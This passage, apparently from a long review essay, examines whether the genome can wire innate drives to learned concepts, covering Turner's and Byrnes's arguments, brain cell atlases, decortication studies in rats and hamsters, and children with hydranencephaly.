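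As with the cortical neurons that learn to respond to birds, the genome therefore can't connect an innate circuit to the concept in advance. Turner infers that it can't specify a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. The same goes for thoughts about cheating on a partner, seeking power or having lower status than someone else, and for some biases, such as continuing a project because of money already spent on it, since no inherited circuit could recognize that a person was in that situation.

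The eye is different, because the cells that carry its signals to the brain are in a predictable place. A circuit connected to them could respond to a face-like pattern and trigger a reward, and newborns' attention to faces may depend on one. This circuit would detect an arrangement of light and dark, but it wouldn't represent the concept of a person.

Turner accepts that genes affect how people feel about death or status. The genome helps to build the whole adult brain, including every concept in it, much as an AI developer's choices help to determine everything a trained system learns. But Turner claims that this influence has to work through fairly simple mechanisms, such as innate rewards and rules for learning. Turner assumes for convenience that the cortex starts out random, and thinks the argument could do without this assumption. But the argument would be weaker if newborns had a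 partly organized cortex, because some concepts might then develop in predictable places.

The genome might be able to refer to a learned concept if concepts settled in the same positions relative to each other in every brain. The visual cortex might learn to detect edges first, then shapes, and then people a little further along, so an innate circuit could find the concept of a person by checking the usual place. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Since blind people care about others as much as anyone does, Turner concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much.

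This is a good argument against a single detector that relies on vision, but a weaker one against a set of detectors that could also use voices or touch. Turner also gives no measurements of how far the concept of a person moves in a blind person's brain.

Turner presents the conclusion as one of three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. The genome found a way to reach learned concepts, and AI developers could solve the same problem.
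2. The genome found a way, but AI developers can't copy it.
3. The genome can't directly reach most of the interesting things that people think about.

Turner favours the third. In the original essay, Turner gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for checking whether someone is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

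The last change, from 8% to 3%, was based partly on a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate can stop people from asking how it develops. This warning is sensible, but it hardly bears on whether a circuit could locate a concept, so it seems a poor reason for the change.

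### Pointing at a concept with examples

A commenter under Turner's essay proposed that the genome could store examples, such as the equivalent of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten and connect it to a reward. The examples would only need to distinguish the tree concept from the others the brain had formed, so the genome wouldn't have to encode the neuron's location or a precise definition of a tree.

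The commenter thought this could work even for death, which follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. Those clues might be enough to identify the right concept in people with very different beliefs about ghosts or an afterlife. This would also explain why small children, who haven't yet formed the concept, put themselves in danger without apparent fear.

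Others in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence from children. Adults often have to explain to them that a dead person isn't asleep or far away, and that death is bad. People could also come to fear death without any circuit devoted to it, because dying would prevent nearly everything else they want. Turner granted that a scheme like this might be possible, but objected that ideas of this kind usually fail when someone tries to make them work, and that the clues are inaccessible too.

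That last objection seems right to me only for some concepts. The genome could perhaps store a crude picture of a tree, because pictures arrive through the eyes. But a child has to learn about illness and unconsciousness, so an innate circuit would have to find those concepts before it could use them to find death.

Ordinary learning can do something similar to searching for the matching neuron, even though such a search sounds far-fetched. Another commenter called this "proxy matching" and gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a crude innate circuit that responds to large things moving nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the chick learns what its parents look like, and the learned recognition gradually takes over from the crude circuit. But a chick that first meets a human, or even a glider, may follow that instead.

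Turner accepts imprinting but doesn't count it as a solution, since the innate circuit responds only to what the chick can see. Turner also asks what crude cue could exist for a concept such as "someone is cheating me". The two sides largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether to call it access to a concept. The remaining factual question is which human concerns have a cue that an innate circuit could detect early in life. One commenter suggested looking for a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Finding one would be strong evidence that the genome has precise control over such concepts, whatever the mechanism.

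### Concepts that come with bodily feelings

One critic argues instead that the genome never had to locate the concept of danger in the cortex. Animals were regulating hunger, avoiding danger and finding mates long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals about the state of the body, which neuroscientists call interoception, and learned to predict them along with sights and sounds. On this view, the cortex learned about danger partly by predicting fear, so whatever it learned was already connected to the older circuits. As a simple demonstration, the critic noted that merely thinking about a threatening person with a weapon produces some of the bodily reactions of fear.

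Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. The weapon example isn't such evidence, because someone who had never heard of guns wouldn't be afraid of one, so experience must have connected the idea to the fear. Still, the reply makes the gap between genes and concepts look smaller. If a kind of situation reliably produces a distinctive bodily state, nearly everyone will form a concept connected to that state, even though the concept's location differs from brain to brain.

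Concern for other people is harder to explain this way, because when a friend breaks an arm, the pain signals go only to the friend's brain.

### Caring about a person without a concept of a person

Byrnes calls the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone may be delighted to hear that Xiu finds them cute, but may not care if they hear the same about Fang. The two thoughts are made of the same kinds of learned material, and the genome couldn't have anticipated Xiu or Fang. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how innate circuits could use both crude cues and bodily feelings to respond to such thoughts.

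Byrnes thinks the brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, and that they all switch on a single signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species. One of the learned predictors then associates the flag with the thoughts that tend to occur when it is on, so that eventually just thinking about a friend can switch it on.

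For this to work, the predictor has to learn from the right thoughts. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the predictor learned from whatever the cortex was doing, the person might come to feel alarmed by Taylor Swift. So the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see.

The most unusual step is how the brain reads another person's feelings. Throughout life, a predictor learns to connect the cortex's representation of a feeling, such as stress, with the person's own bodily stress. When the person notices their colleague Zoe, the flag comes on and draws attention away from the person's own body for a fraction of a second. The cortex's representation of feelings can then settle on whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, the predictor signals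 stress. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat the signal as information about Zoe. Learning has to pause during that moment, or the predictor would learn that Zoe's stress doesn't come with stress in the person's own body, and would stop responding to it.

Byrnes then adds two more innate signals. One records whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy, and the other is physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simplified version is

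reward = other person's apparent pleasure × friend or enemy × stakes.

Suppose that Zoe's pain counts as −4. If she is a friend (+1) and the stakes are ordinary (1), the reward is −4, so her pain is unpleasant to think about and helping her is a relief. If she is a friend and also a boss whose moods matter a lot (2), the reward is −8. If she is an enemy (−1) and the stakes are ordinary, the reward is +4, and her pain is enjoyable. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an innate circuit could make someone care about Zoe without containing any concept of Zoe or of a person.

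The same circuit might explain why people want others to like them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The reward therefore tends to come when a friend is pleased with that person in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls this "Approval Reward" and distinguishes it from "Sympathy Reward", which comes from a friend's happiness in general. The corresponding rewards for enemies lead people to enjoy their enemies' suffering or to provoke them.

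*Social drives 1* also explains why concern for an absent friend doesn't fade. Byrnes compares a visible spider with one that a person only knows is nearby. If the innate reward responded only to visible spiders, the person could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that hidden spiders are harmless. The learned predictor therefore has to affect the reward signal itself, so that the thought of a hidden spider stays unpleasant. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is unhappy can produce a real negative reward each time the thought occurs. This partly explains how a learned value can last without feedback from an innate sense.

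Sympathy does go wrong in the ways we would expect if it came from a circuit that relies on crude cues. Children worry about the suffering of teddy bears, and adults can ignore the suffering of people they have learned to see as less than human. People also look away from someone in distress, which stops the unpleasant feeling without helping anyone. These failures are weak evidence for the theory on their own, since a theory in which people learn all their sympathy from their culture could explain them too.

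Some ordinary reactions fit this account less well. Commenters on *Social drives 1* point out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting the soldier's side to lose, and can admire a rival they dislike. Byrnes could answer that the soldier stops registering as an enemy once injured. But unless someone can measure the friend-or-enemy signal independently, that answer would fit almost any observation. A reader of *Social drives 2*, the follow-up on approval, objected that a wish for approval can explain why people keep enforcing a social rule that others already enforce, but not why anyone began to punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied that such patterns may have non-social origins.

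The theory also makes the riskier prediction that innate social reactions can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, and never to what they see or think. The steering subsystem has its own signals for arousal and pain, so it can use the information that Zoe is stressed, but not the information that she is looking at a saxophone.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure of the particular circuit for compassion and spite. Animal experiments haven't settled the matter. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly with it, but Byrnes points out that they may just find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he still describes the proposal as a sketch. He doesn't know which cells carry the "thinking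 of a conspecific" flag, though his best guess is a small group in the hypothalamus. He suggests finding them by locating the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where they send their signals, and studying each of those targets.

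## What cell atlases show

In 2023 neuroscientists published cell atlases, which are catalogues of the kinds of cell in the whole mouse brain and the whole human brain. These should make it easier to look for one small group of cells in the hypothalamus. They also bear on Byrnes's division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, because a region with a separate innate circuit for each of many jobs may well need many specialized kinds of cell, while a region that learns from scratch could use the same few kinds everywhere.

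### Sorting neurons by the genes they use

Nearly all the cells in an animal carry the same genes, but different cells use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, so the RNA inside a cell indicates which genes are active. To measure this, researchers cut the brain into small pieces and separate the cells, or extract only their nuclei. They attach a different molecular tag to the RNA from each cell. A sequencing machine can read the RNA from thousands of cells at once because the tags identify which cell each piece came from. Software groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate cell type.

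How finely the software divides cells into clusters is partly the researchers' choice. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,998 clusters from about 4.4 million nuclei. The team kept dividing clusters as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the resulting groups. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters from about 4 million cells, using a different procedure. In both atlases, at least 97% of the clusters were neurons. Both teams also measured gene activity in thin slices of brain, where the cells are still in place, to locate each type.

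Most of the variety turned out to be deep in the brain. Yao and colleagues sorted most of their neurons into six large groups:

| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 148 |
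| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The striatum and hypothalamus groups share some clusters, so the figures add up to more than the total, but the midbrain and hindbrain still account for nearly half of all the types. The cortex, counted with the hippocampus and a few related areas, has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major part of the mouse brain. Yao and colleagues sampled far more cells from it but found only a middling number of types there. Langlieb and colleagues ranked the midbrain first for variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which make up the rest of the brainstem.

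The human atlas is coarser but shows a similar pattern. Researchers sorted more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in three donors' brains into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. One loose collection of neurons, mostly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, made up less than 9% of the cells but more than a third of the subclusters. Kimberly Siletti, who led the work at the Karolinska Institute, said in Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that the team was "a bit surprised" by how varied the brainstem was. Sten Linnarsson, another member of the team, suggested in Nordic Life Science's *Cell atlases of the human brain presented in Science* that some of these cells control innate behaviour such as fear, aggression and pain reflexes.

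### Copying old types and adding new ones

Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region. The retina has dozens of neuron types with precise jobs, and Richard Masland, who studied it, once estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types. Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the Langlieb atlas, recount this history in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). To explain the atlas's result, they argue that the brain has two kinds of region, which evolution enlarges in different ways.

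The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus each consist of small units repeated many times, so they can evolve to be larger by adding units, without much change to their design. Chen and Macosko think this is how the human cortex could become twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex in only six million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons divided for longer or more often, producing more copies of the same units.

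The hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (an output region of the basal ganglia) grow by diversification, in which each new function tends to require new cells. For swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order, coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway, and adjust for what is already in the mouth and stomach. This circuit would be of little use for sneezing or keeping warm. Chen and Macosko borrow Byrnes's comparison of these rules to business logic, because the rules are arbitrary and evolution has to add them one at a time.

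They express the contrast as a power law. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of types, then

T = c × Nᵇ

where c is a constant and b is the exponent. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope b. An exponent below 1 means that types increase more slowly than neurons, and an exponent above 1 means that they increase faster. Suppose one region has 100 times as many neurons as another. With an exponent of 0.1 it would have only 1.6 times as many types, but with an exponent of 1.2 it would have about 250 times as many.

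Those two exponents are invented. Chen and Macosko call the learning regions "sublinear" and the steering regions "superlinear" but give no values, so it is hard to judge how well a power law fits, or how strongly the data support a steering exponent above 1. That would be a strong claim, because it means that bigger steering regions have fewer neurons per type, which can't continue forever. Their data also compare regions of the present-day mouse brain, so they can show that the hypothalamus has more types for its size than the cortex, but not how either region grew.

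Researchers disagree about how the brain's cell types evolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the deep regions, which keep the animal alive, have many dedicated cell types that have changed little in evolution, while the types in the cortex and other upper regions have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think the learning regions have kept roughly the same number of types and that even the ancient midbrain is still gaining new ones. Atlases of more species should be able to settle this.

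Cell types also don't divide as neatly as the subsystems in Byrnes's theory. He puts the striatum and much of the amygdala in the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus in the steering subsystem. But Yao and colleagues found that neurons in the striatum-like part of the amygdala closely resemble neurons at the front of the hypothalamus. The two areas may still do different things, but the resemblance makes it harder to use cell types to decide which subsystem a border region belongs to.

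Chen and Macosko cite Byrnes for the division into two subsystems and thank him in their acknowledgements for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so their paper is not an independent discovery of the division. The counts are more independent, because Yao's team worked separately and found much the same distribution of cell types. Yao's team explained that distribution by contrasting survival with adaptation, without using Byrnes's terms.

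### Crude cues, intricate machinery

Accounts of innate drives often describe them as crude. This may mean that a drive responds to a rough cue, as when a chick follows the first large thing that moves, or that the machinery behind the drive is simple. The atlases give some reason to doubt that the machinery is simple, at least for the steering subsystem as a whole.

The parabrachial nuclei, for example, are a small part of the pons that relays signals about taste, breathing and body temperature. Samples from this area in the human atlas contained 147 subclusters of the varied deep neurons, although some of the cells probably came from neighbouring areas. Thousands of specialized types across the hypothalamus and brainstem could allow for many separate drives, and for rules about which one takes priority when an animal is hungry, cold and frightened at once. Chen and Macosko count itch, nausea,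 loneliness and embarrassment among the innate aversions, and compassion and curiosity among the innate drives. They suggest that AI alignment is difficult partly because AI systems lack such an elaborate reward function.

An intricate system can still depend on rough cues. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The migration and the plant growth used to coincide, but the climate has warmed, and the caribou still leave at the same time of year. However many cell types are involved in migration, none seems to detect whether there will be food at the destination. Similarly, a person could have hundreds of innate social reactions without any circuit that represents justice or debt.

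This affects how much of a person's values we should attribute to learning. If innate rewards were limited to food, warmth and a few other things, nearly all the content of an adult's concern for other people would have to come from experience. If they also included many specific social rewards, experience might mostly supply the particular people and causes, while the genome supplied the general shape of the concern. Both possibilities fit Byrnes's theory. The atlases make the second more plausible, but they don't show that any particular social drive exists.

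### What a count of types leaves open

A cell type in these atlases is a pattern of gene activity, which needn't correspond to a function. Neurons of the same type can help with vision in one part of the cortex and with language in another, because they have different connections. Researchers also can't tell from a list of active genes that a cell makes an animal thirsty. They need experiments that switch the cell on or off. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) point out that existing atlases didn't combine gene activity with the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons, and set out to combine them in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*.

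The totals also depend on method. Researchers divided one well-studied family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex, those that produce the signalling molecule somatostatin, into three types in an early sequencing study and six in the next. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number kept doubling or tripling from study to study as researchers sequenced more cells. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. They also found that the deep types tend to differ from each other in fewer genes than the cortical types do, and a simple count ignores how much types differ.

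Still, some known errors would make the deep regions look less varied than they are. Large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain often break when researchers separate the cells, so Yao and colleagues probably missed some types there. The distribution of types also fits Chen and Macosko's account. Although a single area of the mouse cortex contains more types than many of the small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, neighbouring cortical areas share most of their types, while the deep cell groups tend to have their own.

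The variety of cell types doesn't prove that a circuit is innate, either. Both mouse atlases used adult animals, which had been learning for weeks. Langlieb and colleagues think many of their clusters are fixed during development, because the genes that distinguish them include ones known to control how neurons form. But they say that finding out which clusters can change in adulthood will take more data, from animals facing different challenges. Yao and colleagues did a limited test of this by collecting about a million cells at night. The activity of many body-clock genes had changed, but nearly all the night cells fell into the same types as the day cells. So the types aren't just passing states, though a single night is a much smaller change than a lifetime of experience.

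Work on human development also supports an innate origin. A study of the human hypothalamus, described in Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia's Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity of the Human Hypothalamus*, found up to 369 neuron types and matched immature neurons in the developing brain to the adult types they become. Even if the genome specifies the cell types, some of their connections may depend on experience.

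The opposite inference, that a region with few cell types must be wired at random, is even weaker. In the genomic bottleneck experiments of Shuvaev and colleagues, a compact set of instructions produced networks that could recognize digits before any training. The units in those networks all worked the same way, so the skill came from the pattern of connections. A newborn's cortex could likewise have useful wiring among a few repeated cell types, and a cell atlas would not show it.

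### How uniform is the cortex?

Byrnes's argument that the cortex learns from scratch relies partly on the cortex being much the same throughout. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas of the human neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex. The same 24 broad groups of cells appeared consistently across the areas, but the proportions of the excitatory groups varied a lot, and gene activity changed systematically from the front of the brain to the back. The primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, differed most from the others. Its fourth layer, where those signals arrive, is unusually thick and contains some types of neuron that the researchers did not find in any other area.

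The differences are even sharper in mice. *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience*, a review of methods for mapping gene activity, describes a comparison of the visual cortex with an area at the front of the brain. One kind of fourth-layer neuron made up a third of the excitatory neurons in the visual cortex and was missing from the frontal area. Findings like these give some support to the view that evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. The tissue was mature, so visual experience may have produced some of the differences, but it seems unlikely to have produced all of them.

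Chen and Macosko don't dispute that evolution shaped these differences, but they interpret them as hyperparameters, the settings that a machine learning developer chooses before training, such as a network's number of layers or learning speed. A thicker input layer might make an area better at learning from detailed images without giving it any knowledge of their contents. Byrnes takes the same view in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where he predicts that a researcher who understood one area of the neocortex in detail would be well on the way to understanding the rest of the cortex.

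The reply is reasonable, but it is compatible with almost any difference an atlas might reveal. Byrnes allows for innate structure in the cortex, so even a hundred cell types unique to the visual area wouldn't refute him. Only innate skill there would, and the evidence for that would have to come from behaviour rather than cell types.

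## Animals and infants without a working cortex

Researchers can test whether the cortex holds innate skills by studying animals without one. If the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate behaviors, as Byrnes proposes, an animal without a cortex should still eat, play, mate and care for its young, but do much worse at things it has to learn. Newborns provide a less drastic version of the test because their cortex is immature.

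No operation exactly separates the learning subsystem from the steering subsystem as Byrnes defines them. Decortication removes most or all of the cortex, but it usually leaves the striatum, the cerebellum and much of the amygdala. Byrnes thinks these also learn from scratch, so a decorticate animal has lost only part of its learning subsystem. Decerebration cuts across the upper brainstem and disconnects everything in front of the cut. That includes the cortex and striatum, but also the hypothalamus, the part of the steering subsystem that is supposed to supply many of the innate drives.

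### Taste in rats with only a brainstem

Rats with severe brain damage often stop looking for food, so researchers can't learn much about their tastes from how much they eat. In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren solved this by delivering tiny amounts of liquid through a tube into a rat's mouth and studying video of its face frame by frame. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that intact rats licked and swallowed sugar water but made movements that expelled bitter quinine.

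Decerebrate rats reacted in the same ways. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, then tested whether hunger or illness could change these reactions. When hungry, decerebrate rats swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. The researchers also repeatedly followed a new taste with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Intact rats learned to reject the taste, but decerebrate rats kept accepting it.

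This is close to what Byrnes's theory predicts. The rats kept an innate drive, including its adjustment for hunger, but couldn't learn a new dislike. They did have some memory. In *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997), they licked more for strong sugar water than for weak, but only when both were available in the same daily session. Intact rats preferred the stronger solution even when they got the two solutions on different days.

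In intact rats, whether a taste becomes disliked also depends on the kind of bad experience that follows it. Grill describes an experiment in which rats tasted a new sugary drink before nausea, lower-gut discomfort or a foot shock. All three groups learned to drink less of it, to about the same degree, but only the rats that had felt nausea began to react as if it tasted bad. The others still seemed to like it. Learning that something has bad consequences is therefore different from coming to dislike it, and innate circuits may determine which experiences can cause dislike.

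Decerebrate rats were severely impaired in other ways. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) compared ten of them with twelve intact rats. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom, but a pinched tail or a splash of water could make them run, jump and climb with good coordination. The brainstem could produce these movements without the rest of the brain, but not at suitable times.

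The same study included ten "thalamic" rats, which had lost everything above and in front of the thalamus, including the cortex and striatum. They still climbed their cages and examined objects much as intact rats did. But they rejected every taste, even sugar, so their taste reactions were less normal than those of the decerebrate rats, even though they had more of their brains left.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, in which an animal that loses its learning regions keeps its innate reactions. The operation may also have damaged an innate circuit. Cromwell and Berridge found in 1993 that damage to the ventral pallidum made rats react to sugar with disgust. Byrnes can explain the result because he now places parts of the pallidum in the steering subsystem. The thalamic rats would have been harder to explain under his original view that the whole telencephalon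 learned from scratch. He took the pallidum out of that category only in 2024, according to the revision notes to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*.

### Play, mating and parenting

Social behaviour is a harder test, because it involves responding to another animal over time. A mammal's first social task is finding its mother's milk. Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw reported in 1982 that rat pups without a cortex appear to suckle normally and grow into healthy adults. Opossums are born less than two weeks after conception, when the cortex has barely begun to form, yet they climb into the mother's pouch and attach themselves to a teat.

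When young rats wrestle in play, one attacks, the other defends itself, and sometimes one ends up pinned on its back. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, studied rats that had lost their cortex as newborns. At 25 to 40 days old, when rats play most, they attacked their partners as often as intact rats did and were just as likely to defend themselves. But pins were only half as frequent, because these rats used the defensive moves of adults, which seldom lead to a pin.

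In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) also found about half as many pins when two decorticate rats played together. The difference disappeared when a decorticate rat played with an intact one, and decorticate rats invited others to play as often as intact rats did. They thought changes in movement and a weaker sense of touch could explain the drop in pins. In support of this, removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pins by 65%. Numbing the skin on these rats' backs then eliminated pins, but only reduced them in intact rats. The two teams explain the drop differently, but both sets of results suggest that the urge to play comes from below the cortex, while the cortex affects how the animals play.

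Merker's review *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) reports that decorticate rats of either sex can also mate with intact partners, although they omit some parts of the behaviour and perform others badly. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, again with some deficits. An intact partner may help a lot with mating. Whishaw and Kolb concluded in *The mating movements of male decorticate rats* (1985) that males could make the movements without a cortex, but that the female regulated their approaches.

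Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton reported a more selective experiment in *Species-typical behavior of hamsters deprived from birth of the neocortex* (1981). Hamsters without a neocortex grew normally and showed the usual behaviour of their species, including play and maternal care. In other newborns, the researchers also destroyed the cingulate cortex, which lies along the midline of the brain, and the part of the hippocampus beneath it. These hamsters never began to play and were worse at caring for their young.

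MacLean saw this as evidence that the limbic system controls play and parenting. It is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view that both the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus learn from scratch. If Byrnes is right, hamsters must either learn important parts of play and mothering, or lose them because the damage disrupts other regions. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from a third, that some innate social skill is in the cortex.

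Decorticate rats have similar losses. Kolb and Whishaw report that these rats may carry food around but don't hoard it, and go through some of the motions of nest-building but don't finish a nest. The rats also have trouble with skilled movements of the tongue and paws. Hoarding and nest-building look innate, so their loss seems to count against the idea that the cortex starts out useless.

Byrnes could answer that the rat has an innate liking for a warm, enclosed place but has to learn how to make one, just as his imaginary bird has to learn its song. This is possible, but it makes the lesion evidence lopsided, because any behaviour that survives without the cortex supports the theory, while the theory's defenders can explain any that disappears as learned. To test that explanation, someone would have to raise intact rats without anything to build with, then give them material and watch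 their first attempts.

Brains can reorganize after an injury, especially in young animals, so a behaviour that survives surgery in a newborn may depend on tissue that has taken over a function of the cortex. In 1981, Kolb and Whishaw compared rats decorticated in infancy with rats decorticated as adults and found that the two groups had similar losses in learned and species-typical behaviour. This makes reorganization a less likely explanation for what the young rats could still do.

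Behaviour that survives without a cortex may still be learned. Rats and rabbits without a neocortex can learn to act for rewards, perhaps because they still have a striatum. So the play studies don't show that every movement in a play fight is innate, though they are good evidence that the urge to play doesn't depend on the cortex.

### Children born with almost no cortex

Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which most of a child's cortex is destroyed before birth and replaced by fluid, often because the arteries that supply the cortex are blocked. The case report *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* says that the thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and brainstem usually survive, sometimes with part of the occipital lobe at the back of the brain. So these children, like decorticate rats, still have some of Byrnes's learning regions.

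Merker spent a week in October 2004 with five affected families who were on holiday together. The children were between ten months and five years old, and he recorded four hours of video. He had also read more than 26,000 messages exchanged by parents and carers in an online support group. He describes the children as awake and responsive, with smiles, laughter and crying that suited the situation, and with preferences for familiar people, toys and tunes. Merker's main aim was to show that the children are conscious, but their behaviour also bears on the separate question of where values come from.

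*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) later reported a survey of 108 people caring for such children. Between 86 and 95 of them answered each of the questions below.

| Question about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognizes certain voices | 88% |
| Knows a family member from a stranger | 83% |
| Expects events, such as a visit or a television programme | 37% |
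| Understands specific words | 34% |
| Can see, without qualification | 31% |
| Can make choices | 27% |
| Uses words meaningfully | 14% |

Nearly all the children showed signs of pleasure and distress, while words and choices were much rarer. This is roughly what we would expect if basic emotional reactions came from below the cortex and most knowledge depended on the cortex. But children have to learn which voices belong to their family, so some part of these brains is learning about particular people. It could be the basal ganglia or another surviving region. Leftover cortex is less likely to explain voice recognition, because the part that sometimes survives is at the back, in the area that processes vision, and far more of the children could hear than see.

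The survey has weaknesses. Aleman and Merker recruited volunteers through a support group and a website for affected families, and a loving parent may see recognition in a smile that has another cause. Twenty-nine of the children had died by the time of the survey, so some answers depended on memory. Parents could also underestimate their children, because most of these children have severe difficulty moving, and a child who never reaches for a toy may still want it.

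Adults who suffer widespread damage to the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. This seems to contradict the evidence from children with hydranencephaly. Merker argues that in adults the damage also disrupts brainstem systems that had been receiving signals from the cortex. A brainstem that has developed without those signals may work better alone. If so, the rest of the brain has also developed differently in these children. They can show what a human brain can do without most of its cortex, but they are a less reliable guide to what the lower regions do in everyone else.

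Some affected babies seem almost normal at first. According to *Hydranencephaly*, a clinical article, those who survive birth can usually move their arms and legs, suck, and swallow, though some cry weakly or have trouble feeding. More severe symptoms tend to appear after a few days. If a baby with almost no cortex can behave so much like other newborns, the cortex may contribute little to newborn behaviour in general.

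### What newborns can and can't reveal

In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. In infant rats, for example, the motor cortex at first responds to movements without causing them. Psychologists infer what babies know from where they look or how they move. Blumberg and Adolph argue that if the brainstem produces those movements, the movements are poor evidence that a newborn's cortex contains adult-like knowledge.

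Byrnes cites their paper in support of his theory, but he is cautious about newborn experiments. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he gives the example of babies who seem to copy adults sticking out their tongues. Two well-known books treat this as an established fact, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues, so they may just be responding to something interesting. Even when a skill is real, the baby may have learned it, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds.

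Learning can start before birth, too. A fetus hears sounds, moves its limbs and receives signals from its own body. Byrnes suggests that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina might also serve as practice data for the visual system. Prenatal learning means he doesn't have to predict that the cortex is completely useless at birth, but it also makes his theory harder to test.

A commenter under Byrnes's essay raised a related objection. Neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they could see. The commenter argued that evolution would probably have prepared the cortex for edges, since they have always been part of the visual world. Retinal waves might explain some of this selectivity, because they could train the neurons before the eyes open. The neurons would then have learned from data supplied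 by the animal's own body.

Blumberg and Adolph's argument also leaves open whether the newborn cortex is untrained or just unfinished. Teeth and beards grow after birth without being learned, and the cortex could likewise contain an inherited skill that isn't usable until several months after birth. To find out, researchers would have to withhold one kind of experience until the cortex matured and then test the animal. Several teams have done something like this with faces.

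### Faces, with and without experience

John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that babies learn about faces in two stages. A mechanism below the cortex, CONSPEC, draws the newborn's attention to anything arranged roughly like a face, such as two dark patches above a third. A second mechanism, CONLERN, depends on the cortex and learns from what the baby looks at. CONSPEC can therefore be too crude to recognize individuals and still ensure that the cortex sees plenty of faces.

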